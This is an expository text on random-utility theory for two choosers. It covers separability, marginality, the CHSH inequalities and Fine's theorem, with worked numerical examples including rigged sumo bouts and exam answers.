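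The mixture is unique in some narrower classes. Lin proves this for disappointment aversion, which adds to expected utility one parameter for how strongly people react to outcomes worse than the gamble's overall value. Under weighted expected utility, where prizes carry weights as well as utilities, the mixture is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. Both classes are close to expected utility and need only finitely many parameters, so neither feature explains when the mixture is unique.

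Even Gul and Pesendorfer's result compares expected-utility mixtures only with one another. *Random Non-Expected Utility* describes choice frequencies that fit both a population of expected-utility maximisers and a population that contains none, so a good fit does not prove that anyone maximises expected utility.

### What negative weights would allow

The formula for three alternatives still gives an answer when the data violate random utility. Suppose that 30 percent of people choose x from {x, y}, and that {x, z} and {y, z} each split evenly. From {x, y, z}, let 40 percent choose x, 30 percent y and 30 percent z. The formula gives these weights:

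| Ranking | xyz | xzy | yxz | yzx | zxy | zyx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The table is a signed mixture, a set of weights that sum to one but may be negative. These weights reproduce every choice probability. For example, the rankings that put x above y have weights of 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to the required 0.3. But the weight of −0.1 on the ranking zxy cannot be the share of a population with that ranking, because a share cannot be negative.

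Chambers and colleagues prove that signed mixtures of rankings can reproduce every probabilistic rule for one person, however many alternatives there are. The dinner guest's habit, for example, is a signed mixture of rankings, although no ranking fits it. Requiring the rules to be rational therefore has no consequences by itself, and all the testable content of random utility comes from requiring nonnegative weights.

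With four or more alternatives, many signed mixtures fit the same data, and the data are consistent with random utility if at least one of these mixtures has no negative weights. Each Block–Marschak polynomial equals the total weight of a particular group of rankings, and this total is the same in every signed mixture that fits. If a polynomial is negative, all of these mixtures therefore contain a negative weight. If none is negative, Falmagne's theorem guarantees that at least one mixture has no negative weights. This guarantee does not extend to the corresponding polynomials for two people.

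## What must hold when two people's choices are observed together?

Suppose a researcher now watches Bob as well as Ann. Each of them faces either {a, b} or {v, w}, so there are four pairs of menus, and each pair allows four pairs of choices. A joint choice rule gives the probability of each of these sixteen pairs of choices. We write ρ(a, v) for the probability that Ann takes a and Bob takes v, which can only happen when she faces {a, b} and he faces {v, w}. When an alternative can appear on several menus, we write ρ(x, y | A, B) for the probability that Ann takes x from A and Bob takes y from B.

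We could treat Ann and Bob as a single chooser who picks a pair of alternatives. This chooser would face four menus of four pairs each and would have 4⁴ = 256 deterministic rules. If all 256 could be drawn, the earlier proof would apply, and the choice probabilities would only have to be nonnegative and sum to one on each menu. But most of these rules make one person's choice depend on the other's menu. Chambers and colleagues give the example of a copycat, who takes whatever the other person takes if it is available and otherwise follows their own rule. If Ann is the copycat, her own rule is to take b from {a, b}, and Bob always takes a from that menu, then from {a, b} she takes a when he faces {a, b} and b when he faces {v, w}.

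A joint choice rule is separable if a draw that excludes all such dependence can produce it. The draw selects a pair of deterministic rules, one per person, and each person applies their own rule to their own menu. Every card in the box now has two halves. Ann and Bob tear the card down the middle and carry their halves into separate rooms, where each sees only their own menu and does what their half prescribes. With ν(c₁, c₂) as the weight on the card that gives Ann the rule c₁ and Bob the rule c₂,

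ρ(x, y | A, B) = Σ ν(c₁, c₂),

where the sum runs over all cards with c₁(A) = x and c₂(B) = y. Ann and Bob have four rules each, so there are sixteen kinds of card. Separability therefore excludes 240 of the 256 rules for the pair, even though it excludes none of Ann's rules or Bob's.

The same definitions cover one person who makes two choices. "Ann" and "Bob" can be a shopper choosing a cereal and a shampoo, or a voter in 2016 and the same voter in 2020. For the shopper, separability means making each decision as if the other did not exist, which psychologists call narrow bracketing. These interpretations require that the first choice leaves the second menu unchanged. A shopper with a fixed budget may not satisfy this, because buying an expensive cereal can leave too little money for some shampoos.

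### Correlated choices can be separable

Suppose the two halves of each card carry the same rule, with the weights from Ann's original box: 0.4 on (a, w), 0.1 on (b, w), 0.2 on (a, v) and 0.3 on (b, v). The joint choice rule is then as follows, with Ann's choices in the rows and Bob's in the columns.

| Ann \ Bob | a | b | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| b | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
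| v | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| w | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Whenever Ann and Bob face the same menu, they make the same choice. Their choices are perfectly correlated yet separable, since neither needs to know the other's menu or choice. If their choices were independent, they would both take a from {a, b} with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 instead of 0.6.

Two people's choices are often correlated. Chambers and colleagues imagine an economist who records whether two people choose snow boots or flip-flops but does not record the season. The choices tend to match if the two people live in the same hemisphere and to differ if they live in opposite hemispheres. In both cases the season explains the correlation, and neither person influences the other.

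Independent choices are always separable, because we can fill in the two halves of each card with separate draws. Separable choices need not be independent, as the table shows. They can reflect shared tastes, shared information and even a coin toss that both people saw before they parted, but the two people cannot coordinate in a way that depends on both menus.

Observing a second person can also determine weights that one person's choices leave open. Ann's choice probabilities alone are consistent with any weight between 0.1 and 0.5 on the rule (a, w). If the joint rule is separable, the zeros in the table imply that the two halves of every card agree. Ann's choice from {a, b} and Bob's choice from {v, w} then show both answers on a single card, so the weight on (a, w) must be 0.4.

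### Deriving marginality

In the table, Ann takes a with probability 0.6 + 0 when Bob faces {a, b}, and with probability 0.2 + 0.4 when he faces {v, w}. The two sums are equal, as separability requires. To see why, fix Ann's menu A and her choice x, and add the joint probabilities over Bob's possible choices from B. Let [c(A) = x] be 1 if the rule c takes x from A, and 0 otherwise.

1. By the definition of separability, the sum is Σ_y Σ ν(c₁, c₂) [c₁(A) = x] [c₂(B) = y], where the inner sum runs over all cards.
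2. Only the last factor involves y, so we can add up over y first, which gives Σ ν(c₁, c₂) [c₁(A) = x] × Σ_y [c₂(B) = y].
3. Bob's rule takes exactly one alternative from B, so the sum over y is 1 for every card.
4. This leaves Σ ν(c₁, c₂) [c₁(A) = x], the total weight of the cards on which Ann's half takes x from A.

Bob's menu B does not appear in the last expression, so Ann's probability of choosing x is the same whatever menu Bob faces. By the same argument, Bob's probabilities do not depend on Ann's menu. The property that neither person's choice probabilities depend on the other's menu is called marginality.

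The last step requires the weights to be the same for every pair of menus. Choice frequencies can never refute this assumption for a single chooser, but they can for two people. Suppose that in half of all couples both partners follow (a, v), and in the other half both follow (b, w). If an experimenter assigns menus at random, Bob takes a from {a, b} half the time, whatever Ann faces. But if the first kind of couple makes up 80 percent of the couples in which Ann faces {a, b} and only 20 percent of those in which she faces {v, w}, Bob's probability of taking a is 0.8 when Ann faces {a, b} and 0.2 when she faces {v, w}. Marginality then fails because the mixture depends on Ann's menu, even though neither partner has influenced the other. Marginality would still hold if the menus affected only how Ann's rules are paired with Bob's, and not how common each person's rules are.

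To detect influence, a researcher has to vary the menus. A talk by Chambers and colleagues gives two examples. In one, two people each guess whether an unknown state is high or low, using correlated private signals. In the other, two children each go to a public or a private school, and each child's preference may depend on where the other goes. In both examples, the pair makes matching choices 80 percent of the time, and each person takes each option half the time. The examples differ when the second person has only one option. The first guesser still says "high" half the time, but the first child's probability of choosing the public school rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when the other child can only go there.

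Correlation does imply influence in one popular model, the two-person version of logit. Each pair of alternatives has a positive number m(x, y), and the probability of choosing the pair is proportional to it. If Bob's menu contains only y, Ann chooses between a and b in the ratio m(a, y) to m(b, y). Marginality requires this ratio to be the same for every y, so m(x, y) must be the product of a number that depends only on x and one that depends only on y, which makes the two choices independent. Chambers and colleagues therefore suggest measuring influence by how far m is from such a product. This measure is reasonable only if the model is right, since two people whose choices are correlated only because they share the same weather would also appear to influence each other.

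### One condition with several names

Economists first stated the condition around 2021. Li (2021), in *An Axiomatization of Stochastic Utility*, calls it marginal consistency and applies it to one person who chooses in two periods. Li's data consist of choice probabilities for the first period and choice probabilities for the second period given the first menu and the first choice. This setup assumes half of marginality, because the first-period probabilities cannot vary with the second menu. Marginal consistency adds the other half, which is that second-period choice probabilities, averaged over first choices, do not depend on the first menu. The half that Li assumes could fail if people know the later menu in advance and plan for it.

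Li derives the condition from the law of total probability (LTP) and notes that the economist Tomasz Strzalecki had stated it as the "LTP axiom". Kashaev and colleagues also credit Strzalecki with an early statement of it for choice. The name marginality comes from Chambers and colleagues, who first circulated their paper as "Influence and Correlated Choice". Psychologists have a closely related condition called marginal selectivity.

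Physicists call this condition no-signalling and apply it to two distant measuring devices, whose settings correspond to menus and whose readings correspond to choices. If changing the setting of one device changed how often the other gave each reading, someone could use the setting to send a message. In the school example, anyone who watched only the first child over many repetitions could work out whether the second child had a choice of school.

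### A wrestling match that fails the condition

Kashaev and colleagues give an example in which marginality fails, using a simplified version of sumo modelled on a study of real matches. A wrestler who wins eight matches in a row gets a large promotion, so one with seven straight wins is "on the bubble" and has more at stake than usual. Each wrestler either fights hard or holds back. These two options never change, and the wrestler's situation takes the place of the menu.

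Let Ann and Bob be the wrestlers. For a wrestler who is not on the bubble, a means fighting hard and b means holding back. For a wrestler who is on the bubble, v means fighting hard and w means holding back. In every match exactly one of them fights hard and wins. If both or neither are on the bubble, each is equally likely to win. If only one is, they rig the match so that wrestler wins with probability γ, which is greater than one half.

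| Ann \ Bob | a | b | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 − γ |
| b | 1/2 | 0 | γ | 0 |
| v | 0 | γ | 0 | 1/2 |
| w | 1 − γ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

When Ann is not on the bubble, she fights hard with probability 1/2 if Bob is not on it either, and 1 − γ if he is. When she is on the bubble, the probability is γ if Bob is not on it and 1/2 if he is. With γ = 0.7, Bob being on the bubble lowers her probability of fighting hard from 0.5 to 0.3 in the first case and from 0.7 to 0.5 in the second. Marginality would require γ = 1/2.

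The wrestlers can behave in perfectly opposite ways without violating the condition. If γ is one half, one wrestler still fights hard and the other holds back in every match, but the table is separable. On half the cards, Ann always fights hard and Bob always holds back, and on the other half the roles are reversed. Kashaev and colleagues note that this could happen honestly if winning takes a lot of effort for one wrestler whenever it takes little for the other.

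They treat the failure as evidence of rigging because they assume that results depend only on skill, and that being on the bubble does not change a wrestler's skill. The conclusion also depends on whether a researcher records effort or results. If Ann honestly tries harder on the bubble, she wins more and Bob loses more. A test that treated winning and losing as the wrestlers' choices would then find a violation even without collusion.

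### Combining Ann's restrictions with Bob's

We can also derive marginality by combining the separate restrictions on each person. This method works for any set of permitted rules, and it shows which other conditions to look for.

The first step is to write each restriction on Ann as a weighted sum of her choice probabilities that cannot be negative. Nonnegativity gives four of these, one for each alternative. Adding-up requires the two menus to have the same total, which we can write as a pair of opposite inequalities:

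ρ(a) + ρ(b) − ρ(v) − ρ(w) ≥ 0 and −ρ(a) − ρ(b) + ρ(v) + ρ(w) ≥ 0.

We set the common total to one separately. Bob has the same six inequalities.

To combine an inequality for Ann with one for Bob, multiply her coefficient on x by his coefficient on y, and use the result as the coefficient on ρ(x, y). This operation is the Kronecker product. For example, the Kronecker product of the lists (1, −1) and (2, 3) is (2, 3, −2, −3), which contains one number for each way of pairing an entry from the first list with an entry from the second. The separable restrictions are all the inequalities that we get by combining every inequality for Ann with every inequality for Bob. There are 6 × 6 = 36 of them, and they fall into three groups:

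- Nonnegativity combined with nonnegativity gives ρ(x, y) ≥ 0 for each of the sixteen pairs of choices.
- Adding-up for one person combined with nonnegativity for the other gives sixteen inequalities, which form eight equations. For example, Ann's adding-up and Bob's nonnegativity for a give ρ(a, a) + ρ(b, a) = ρ(v, a) + ρ(w, a). Bob's probability of taking a is therefore the same for both of Ann's menus, as marginality requires.
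- Adding-up combined with adding-up gives the last four inequalities, which follow from marginality.

If Ann and Bob may each use any deterministic rule, the separable restrictions therefore amount to nonnegativity, adding-up and marginality.

When a theory allows fewer rules, there are more inequalities to combine. Suppose that both Ann and Bob follow rankings of x, y and z. Regularity says that neither of them becomes less likely to take x when z leaves the menu {x, y, z}. With S for the small menu {x, y} and L for the large one, the combined inequality is

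ρ(x, x | S, S) − ρ(x, x | L, S) − ρ(x, x | S, L) + ρ(x, x | L, L) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the share of couples in which each partner would take x from the small menu and z from the large one. Suppose both partners take x in 40 percent of couples when neither has z available, in 30 percent when only one has it, whichever partner that is, and in 10 percent when both do. The left-hand side is then 40 − 30 − 30 + 10 = −10 percent, which is impossible for a share. Such percentages can satisfy marginality and each person's own regularity condition, so the combined inequality is an additional restriction. Li, and independently Chambers and colleagues, extended the Block–Marschak polynomials to two people in this way.

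### Why every separable rule satisfies these restrictions

Start with a single card. Ann takes x and Bob takes y with probability 1 if both halves of the card prescribe these choices, and with probability 0 otherwise. The joint probability is therefore the product of a 0 or 1 for Ann and a 0 or 1 for Bob. Because the coefficients of a combined inequality are products as well, its left-hand side splits into two factors. If h(x) are the coefficients of Ann's inequality and k(y) those of Bob's, a card with the rules c₁ and c₂ gives

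Σ_x h(x) [c₁ takes x] × Σ_y k(y) [c₂ takes y].

The first factor is the left-hand side of Ann's inequality for the rule c₁. It is nonnegative because every permitted rule satisfies her restrictions. The second factor is nonnegative for the same reason, so the product is too. A mixture averages these products over the cards, so the result is also nonnegative. Every separable joint choice rule therefore satisfies every separable restriction. Kashaev and colleagues prove this for any finite number of people and any sets of permitted rules.

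### Why the list looks complete

For one person who may use any rule, the only restrictions are nonnegativity and adding-up. Kashaev and colleagues say an observer could reasonably expect these two restrictions and marginality to be the only ones for two people.

Separability implies no equations beyond adding-up and marginality. Adding-up determines four of the sixteen probabilities and marginality determines another four, which leaves eight. Changing the mix of the sixteen kinds of card can vary all eight independently. Chambers and colleagues prove more generally that a joint choice rule satisfies marginality exactly when some signed mixture of pairs of rules produces it.

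Second, the list is complete if Bob has only one menu. To fill in a card, we first draw Bob's choice y with its observed probability, which by marginality is the same for both of Ann's menus. For each of her menus, we then draw her choice separately, using the probabilities observed when Bob chose y. The resulting cards reproduce the data, and Ann's half of each card does not depend on Bob's menu.

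If Bob has two menus, the same construction would require Ann's choice probabilities given his choices from both. The data cannot include these probabilities, because Bob faces only one menu at a time. Some joint choice rules satisfy every restriction on the list even though no set of cards can produce them. Kashaev and colleagues call these rules entangled.

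## Are nonnegativity, adding-up and marginality enough?

They are not. Call a and v the first options on their menus, and b and w the second options. Ann and Bob match when both take a first option or both take a second option. Suppose they always match, except when both of them face {v, w}, and then they never do. Suppose also that each of them takes each option half the time. This fixes all sixteen probabilities, with Ann's choices in the rows and Bob's in the columns:

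| Ann \ Bob | a | b | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| v | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| w | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Chambers and colleagues use this example, with other labels, to prove that marginality does not imply separability. No entry is negative, and the four entries for each pair of menus sum to one. Marginality holds because the left and right halves of each row both sum to one half, as do the two halves of each column. For example, Ann takes v with probability 1/2 + 0 when Bob faces {a, b}, and with probability 0 + 1/2 when he faces {v, w}. Someone who watched only Ann would see her choose each available option half the time, whatever Bob's menu. The table therefore satisfies all 36 separable restrictions.

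### No card fits the table

Suppose a box of cards produced these probabilities. Then no card in the box can prescribe a pair of choices that has probability zero in the table. Take a card on which Ann's half prescribes v from {v, w}.

1. Ann never takes v while Bob takes b, so Bob's half must prescribe a from {a, b}.
2. Bob never takes a while Ann takes b, so Ann's half must prescribe a from {a, b}.
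3. Ann never takes a while Bob takes w, so Bob's half must prescribe v from {v, w}.

When both face {v, w}, this card makes both take v, which never happens in the table, so the box contains no such card. The same argument, with the first and second options exchanged, rules out every card on which Ann's half prescribes w. Her half must prescribe either v or w, so no card is left.

The contradiction depends on all four pairs of menus. If Ann and Bob never faced {v, w} together, two kinds of card would reproduce their behaviour on the other three pairs, one listing the first option from every menu and the other listing the second.

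Cards cannot explain even part of this behaviour. Chambers and colleagues point out that splitting off any portion of the data as separable leaves negative probabilities in the remainder. Each of the sixteen cards prescribes, for at least one pair of menus, choices that Ann and Bob never make, so putting even a small weight on it would give those choices positive probability.

### The CHSH inequalities

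This argument relies on zeros, and people rarely match perfectly. A more general test needs a limit on how often they can match.

Write A₁ and A₂ for the answers on Ann's half of a card, to {a, b} and {v, w} respectively, and B₁ and B₂ for Bob's. Let each answer be +1 for a first option and −1 for a second. The product A₁B₁ is then +1 if Ann and Bob match when both face {a, b}, and −1 if they do not. For each card, compute

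S = A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂).

If Bob's two answers are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is zero and the second is 2 or −2. So S is 2 or −2 whichever card we pick.

Now average over the box. Let E₁₂ be the average of A₁B₂, with Ann's menu in the first subscript and Bob's in the second, and define the other three averages in the same way. Each is the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch for that pair of menus, so a researcher can estimate it from choices. An average of numbers that are all 2 or −2 cannot lie outside that range, so

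−2 ≤ E₁₁ + E₁₂ + E₂₁ − E₂₂ ≤ 2.

The four terms come from four different sets of occasions. We can add them as if they came from the same cards only because the mixture does not depend on the menus.

The minus sign can go in front of any other term instead. This gives four sums, each with a lower and an upper bound. These eight bounds are the CHSH inequalities, named after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. In the table above, one of these sums is 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4.

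*Why quantum correlations are shocking* (Hall, 2024) derives the same bound without any coding. The derivation uses four statements about a card. The first three are that the answers match for the first, second and third pairs of menus, and the fourth is that they do not match for the fourth pair. If the first three statements are true, all four answers are equal, so the fourth statement is false. At most three statements can therefore be true of any card, so their probabilities cannot sum to more than 3. This is one of the bounds in the axiom of revealed stochastic preference.

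Rearranged, the bound requires that the probability of a mismatch for one pair of menus not exceed the sum of the mismatch probabilities for the other three pairs. This also resembles the triangle condition for random utility. In the counterexample, the first probability is 1 and the sum is 0.

Eight of the sixteen cards give S = 2, and each fits the pattern of the table for three pairs of menus and breaks it for one. The other eight give S = −2, and each fits the pattern for one pair and breaks it for three. Because marginality holds, some signed mixture of the cards must produce the table. One such mixture gives each card of the first kind a weight of 3/16 and each card of the second kind a weight of −1/16. Three cards of the first kind and one of the second make both Ann and Bob take a, so ρ(a, a) = 9/16 − 1/16 = 1/2. One card of the first kind and three of the second make Ann take a and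 Bob take b, so ρ(a, b) = 3/16 − 3/16 = 0.

### How much matching is too much?

Kashaev and colleagues soften the example by replacing every 1/2 in the table with a number α and every 0 with β, where α + β = 1/2. Every row and column still gives each option a probability of one half, so marginality holds for any α. Ann and Bob now match with probability 2α for the first three pairs of menus, and mismatch with probability 2α for the fourth. The sum of correlations is

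8(α − β) = 16α − 4,

which is greater than 2 when α is greater than 3/8. In other words, Ann and Bob can follow the pattern 75 percent of the time for every pair of menus, but no more.

When α is 1/4, they choose as if tossing separate fair coins. When α is 3/8, the rule is still separable, because we can put a weight of 1/8 on each of the eight cards with S = 2. Each pair of menus is the exception for two of these cards, so the pattern holds for that pair on the other six. At α = 0.4, the rule is entangled, although all sixteen probabilities are positive. The pattern need not hold with the same probability for all four pairs. Hall gives the example of 80, 80, 80 and 70 percent, which add up to 310 percent, above the limit of 300.

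Strong correlation alone does not violate the bound. When both halves of every card had the same rule, Ann and Bob always made the same choice from the same menu, and the largest of their CHSH sums was exactly 2. To be entangled, a rule must combine matches and mismatches in a way that no fixed set of answers can.

This combination can be hard to spot. In an example from Kashaev and colleagues, two students each sit either a midterm or a final, and each exam has a single true-or-false question. Let a and b stand for "true" and "false" on the midterm, and v and w for "true" and "false" on the final. A teacher who wants the students to pass gives them the correct answer most of the time, but cannot when both sit the final, because invigilators are present. Assuming the same answer is correct on both exams, this help makes the students' answers match.

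| Ann \ Bob | a | b | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| v | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| w | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Bob answers "true" on 60 percent of his midterms, whichever exam Ann sits. All their other answers are equally likely to be "true" or "false", whichever exam the other person sits, so marginality holds. The correlations are 0.4, 1, 0.8 and 0, with 0 when both sit the final, because their answers are then independent. But 0.4 + 1 + 0.8 − 0 = 2.2, and drawing a deterministic rule at random can give at most 2.

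We can see what is wrong from the mismatch form of the inequality. If Ann and Bob answered from cards, her midterm answer would differ from his midterm answer on 30 percent of the cards, her final answer would differ from his midterm answer on 10 percent, and her midterm answer would never differ from his final answer. All four answers would then be equal on at least 60 percent of the cards, so the students should match at least 60 percent of the time when both sit the final, but they match only 50 percent of the time. This low rate in the invigilated room exposes the teacher only when combined with the other three rates.

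### Fine's theorem

Marginality and the CHSH inequalities are necessary for a joint choice rule to be separable. In 1982, the philosopher Arthur Fine proved that together they are also sufficient in the smallest case, with two people, two menus each and two options per menu.

Marginality and the CHSH inequalities do not imply each other. The counterexample satisfies marginality but violates a CHSH inequality. In the rigged sumo matches, marginality fails but the CHSH inequalities hold, because exactly one wrestler fights hard in every match and so all four correlations are −1. *Contextuality, Complementarity, Signaling, and Bell tests* (2022) notes that Fine took marginality for granted and wrote four inequalities in a different form, from which the CHSH inequalities follow.

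When Bob has two menus, nobody can observe how his answers to them are related, and the proof has to deal with this gap in the data. Hall, building on Fine's work, therefore asks whether a single guess about how the two answers are related can fit the data for both of Ann's menus.

In the classroom example, if Ann sits the midterm, her answer matches Bob's final answer on every card and his midterm answer on 70 percent of them, so Bob's own two answers must agree on exactly 70 percent of the cards. If she sits the final, her answer matches his midterm answer on 90 percent of the cards and his final answer on 50 percent, so his two answers must agree on between 40 and 60 percent, which contradicts the first result.

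The general argument follows the same lines. Let C be the unknown correlation between Bob's two answers, which is the share of cards on which they agree minus the share on which they differ. The data for Ann's menu {a, b} require

|E₁₁ + E₁₂| − 1 ≤ C ≤ 1 − |E₁₁ − E₁₂|,

and the data for {v, w} require the same with E₂₁ and E₂₂. These two intervals overlap if the lower end of each is no higher than the upper end of the other, which means that

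|E₁₁ + E₁₂| + |E₂₁ − E₂₂| ≤ 2 and |E₂₁ + E₂₂| + |E₁₁ − E₁₂| ≤ 2.

Without the absolute value signs, these are the eight CHSH inequalities.

How often Bob takes each option gives a third interval for C, because two answers that are both usually "true" must often agree. This interval overlaps with each of the other two, since marginality lets us fill in cards for either of Ann's menus taken alone. Three intervals on a line that overlap in pairs always have a point in common, so some value of C lies in all three. *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem* (Halliwell, 2014) gives algebra for three two-valued quantities which implies that there are no other requirements. To fill in a card, we draw Bob's two answers with this correlation. We then draw Ann's answer to each menu separately, with probabilities that depend on both of Bob's answers.

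Halliwell also gives a geometric proof for the case where each person takes each option half the time. We represent each of the four answers by an arrow from a common point in space, and draw a direction at random. An answer is +1 if its arrow points to the same side as the random direction, and −1 otherwise. The probability that two answers differ is then proportional to the angle between their arrows. We need to place two arrows for Ann and two for Bob so that the four angles between her arrows and his match the given probabilities. We first lay the arrows flat in a fan, with the three angles between neighbouring arrows correct. The angle between the two outermost arrows is then the sum of these three, and folding the outer parts of the fan inwards makes it smaller. One CHSH inequality ensures that the fourth angle we need is at most this sum, and the others ensure that we can reach it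 by folding.

*A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Quantum Realizability of Correlations* (2025) states the theorem for any individual choice frequencies, not only when each person takes each option half the time. These frequencies do not appear in the CHSH inequalities, so once marginality holds, the four correlations alone determine whether a rule is separable.

Fine's result also covers people who really do randomise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bell's Theorem* lists five statements that Fine proved equivalent. Two of them are that the data fit a model with fixed answers, and that the data fit a model in which shared information determines only probabilities and each side then randomises privately. For Ann and Bob, a card could prescribe a loaded coin instead of a choice, and each of them could toss it after entering the room. Private randomisation of this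 kind cannot explain an entangled rule, because it produces no new joint choice rules: they could make every toss beforehand and write the results on the card.

### The same inequalities in physics

Economists took these inequalities from physics, but George Boole had already considered inequalities of this type in 1862, as conditions for a set of probabilities to come from one joint distribution.

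In 1935, Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete, which suggested that particles might carry hidden information that determines measurement results. Two particles from the same source would then be like two halves of a card that lists a result for each measurement setting, as a deterministic choice rule lists a choice for each menu. John Bell proved in 1964 that no such cards can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. According to Hall, Bell's original inequality assumed perfect correlations, which no experiment can achieve. Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt published a version without this assumption in 1969, and many experiments have since violated it.

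Quantum mechanics allows the CHSH sum to reach 2√2, or about 2.83. In 1994, Sandu Popescu and Daniel Rohrlich asked why it does not go higher. The impossibility of sending messages faster than light does not explain the limit. As Rohrlich and Popescu (1995) summarise in *Nonlocality as an axiom for quantum theory*, correlations can reach 4, the largest value that arithmetic allows, without carrying a message. They cite other physicists who had studied the same question from 1985 onwards. Chambers and colleagues' counterexample has the same pattern, with people in place of particles.

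The theorems are about probabilities, so they hold whatever produces the data, and they don't assume anything quantum about Ann and Bob. Kashaev and colleagues took the word "entangled" from physics. Physicists have never observed particles that reach 4, but two people who both know both menus could reach it with one shared coin.

### The shape of the two sets

The joint choice rules that satisfy marginality form an eight-dimensional convex shape. The separable rules form a smaller eight-dimensional convex shape inside it, with sixteen corners, one for each card. Barrett, Linden and colleagues show in *Non-local correlations as an information theoretic resource* that the larger shape has the same sixteen corners and eight entangled ones.

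In each extra corner, one of the four pairs of menus is the exception. Ann and Bob either match for the other three pairs and mismatch for the exception, or the reverse. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 rules, and in all of them each person takes each option half the time. Renaming the menus and options turns any of these rules into any other, so the counterexample is the only extra corner in this setting, up to renaming.

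Sixteen flat faces bound the larger shape, one for each probability that cannot be negative. The smaller shape has eight further faces, one for each CHSH inequality. Each of these faces cuts off a single entangled corner, at which the corresponding sum reaches 4 in absolute value. The pieces that they cut off do not overlap. To see this, write each inequality as a sum that cannot exceed 2, changing all the signs for the lower bounds. Any two of these sums add up to at most 4, so they cannot both exceed 2. For example,

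(E₁₁ + E₁₂ + E₂₁ − E₂₂) + (E₁₁ + E₁₂ − E₂₁ + E₂₂) = 2(E₁₁ + E₁₂) ≤ 4.

An entangled rule therefore violates exactly one CHSH inequality. Broom, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Bell non-locality in the presence of signaling*, use the size of the violation to bound the share of occasions on which ordinary cards could be at work. If marginality holds and the largest CHSH sum is S > 2, this share is at most (4 − S)/2. The bound is zero for the counterexample and 80 percent for the softened version with α = 0.4. In the classroom, where S is 2.2, cards could account for up to 90 percent of the exam sessions. In the rest, at least one student's answer must depend on which exam the other is sitting.

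## Why do the separable restrictions fall short, and when are they enough?

The separable restrictions fail to rule out one kind of coordination. Ann's mixture of rules can change with Bob's menu, which a single distribution over pairs of rules does not allow. Marginality still holds if her choice frequencies stay the same, and this can happen only if two different mixtures produce the same frequencies. If at least one person's choice frequencies always determine their mixture of permitted rules, the separable restrictions are enough.

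### Two mixtures with the same frequencies

In the counterexample, Ann and Bob match for every pair of menus except when both face {v, w}, when they never match. We can therefore infer a complete rule for Ann from any one of Bob's answers.

| Bob's menu | Ann's rule if Bob takes the first option | Ann's rule if Bob takes the second option |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | (a, v) | (b, w) |
| {v, w} | (a, w) | (b, v) |

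Bob takes each option half the time, so Ann's mixture is half (a, v) and half (b, w) when he faces {a, b}, and half (a, w) and half (b, v) when he faces {v, w}. The two mixtures have no rule in common, but in both of them Ann takes each of her options half the time. In her square, each mixture is the midpoint of a different diagonal, so both lie at the centre.

Marginality compares only the points in the square, so it detects a change in Ann's mixture only if the point moves. If her permitted rules formed a triangle instead, each point would come from only one mixture, so any change in the mixture would move the point.

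### Mixtures with negative weights

A joint choice rule satisfies marginality exactly when some signed mixture of pairs of rules produces it, as Chambers and colleagues proved. One direction is easy. Marginality is a set of equations that every card satisfies, and a weighted sum of cards satisfies them too, whatever the signs of the weights. For the other direction we have to find the weights. Cut down to two menus each, a proof by Kashaev and colleagues leads to this construction:

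1. Under marginality, nine of the sixteen probabilities determine the rest. They are those in which Ann takes a, b or v and Bob takes a, b or v. For example, ρ(w, a) = ρ(a, a) + ρ(b, a) − ρ(v, a).
2. For each of these three choices, some combination of Ann's rules gives that choice a value of 1 and the other two a value of 0. The rule (a, w) does this for a, and (b, w) does it for b. For v, we take (a, v) minus (a, w). The same combinations work for Bob.
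3. Pairing one of Ann's combinations with one of Bob's gives signed weights on cards that produce 1 for one of the nine pairs of choices and 0 for the other eight. We multiply each set of weights by the observed probability of its pair and add them all up. The total reproduces the nine probabilities and satisfies marginality, so it reproduces all sixteen.

For the counterexample, the signed mixture from the previous section has these weights in sixteenths, with Ann's rules in the rows and Bob's in the columns. The CHSH value is 2 for cards marked 3 and −2 for cards marked −1.

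| Ann \ Bob | (a, v) | (a, w) | (b, v) | (b, w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, v) | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| (a, w) | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| (b, v) | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| (b, w) | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

The entries add up to 24 − 8 = 16, so the weights sum to one. Each observed probability is the sum of four entries, from two of Ann's rules and two of Bob's. For example, Ann and Bob both take a on the four cards in the top left corner. All sixteen sums are either 8 or 0, so no observed probability is negative, even though some of the weights are.

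Many other signed mixtures give the same table. One uses only four cards, with we 1/2 on each of (a, v)–(a, v), (a, w)–(b, v) and (b, v)–(b, w), and −1/2 on (a, v)–(b, v), where Ann's rule is listed first. Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, calculate that the matrix of sixteen cards has rank 9, so the weights can vary in seven independent directions without changing the table.

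But the total weight on the cards with a CHSH value of −2 is the same in every signed mixture that fits. Call it N. The other cards then have a total weight of 1 − N, so the observed CHSH sum is

S = 2(1 − N) − 2N = 2 − 4N.

Hence N = (2 − S)/4. The counterexample has S = 4, so N is −1/2 in both signed mixtures above and in any other. In the classroom example, S is 2.2, so N is −0.05. The inequality S ≤ 2 therefore requires the total weight of eight particular kinds of card to be nonnegative, just as the nonnegativity of a Block–Marschak polynomial does for a group of rankings.

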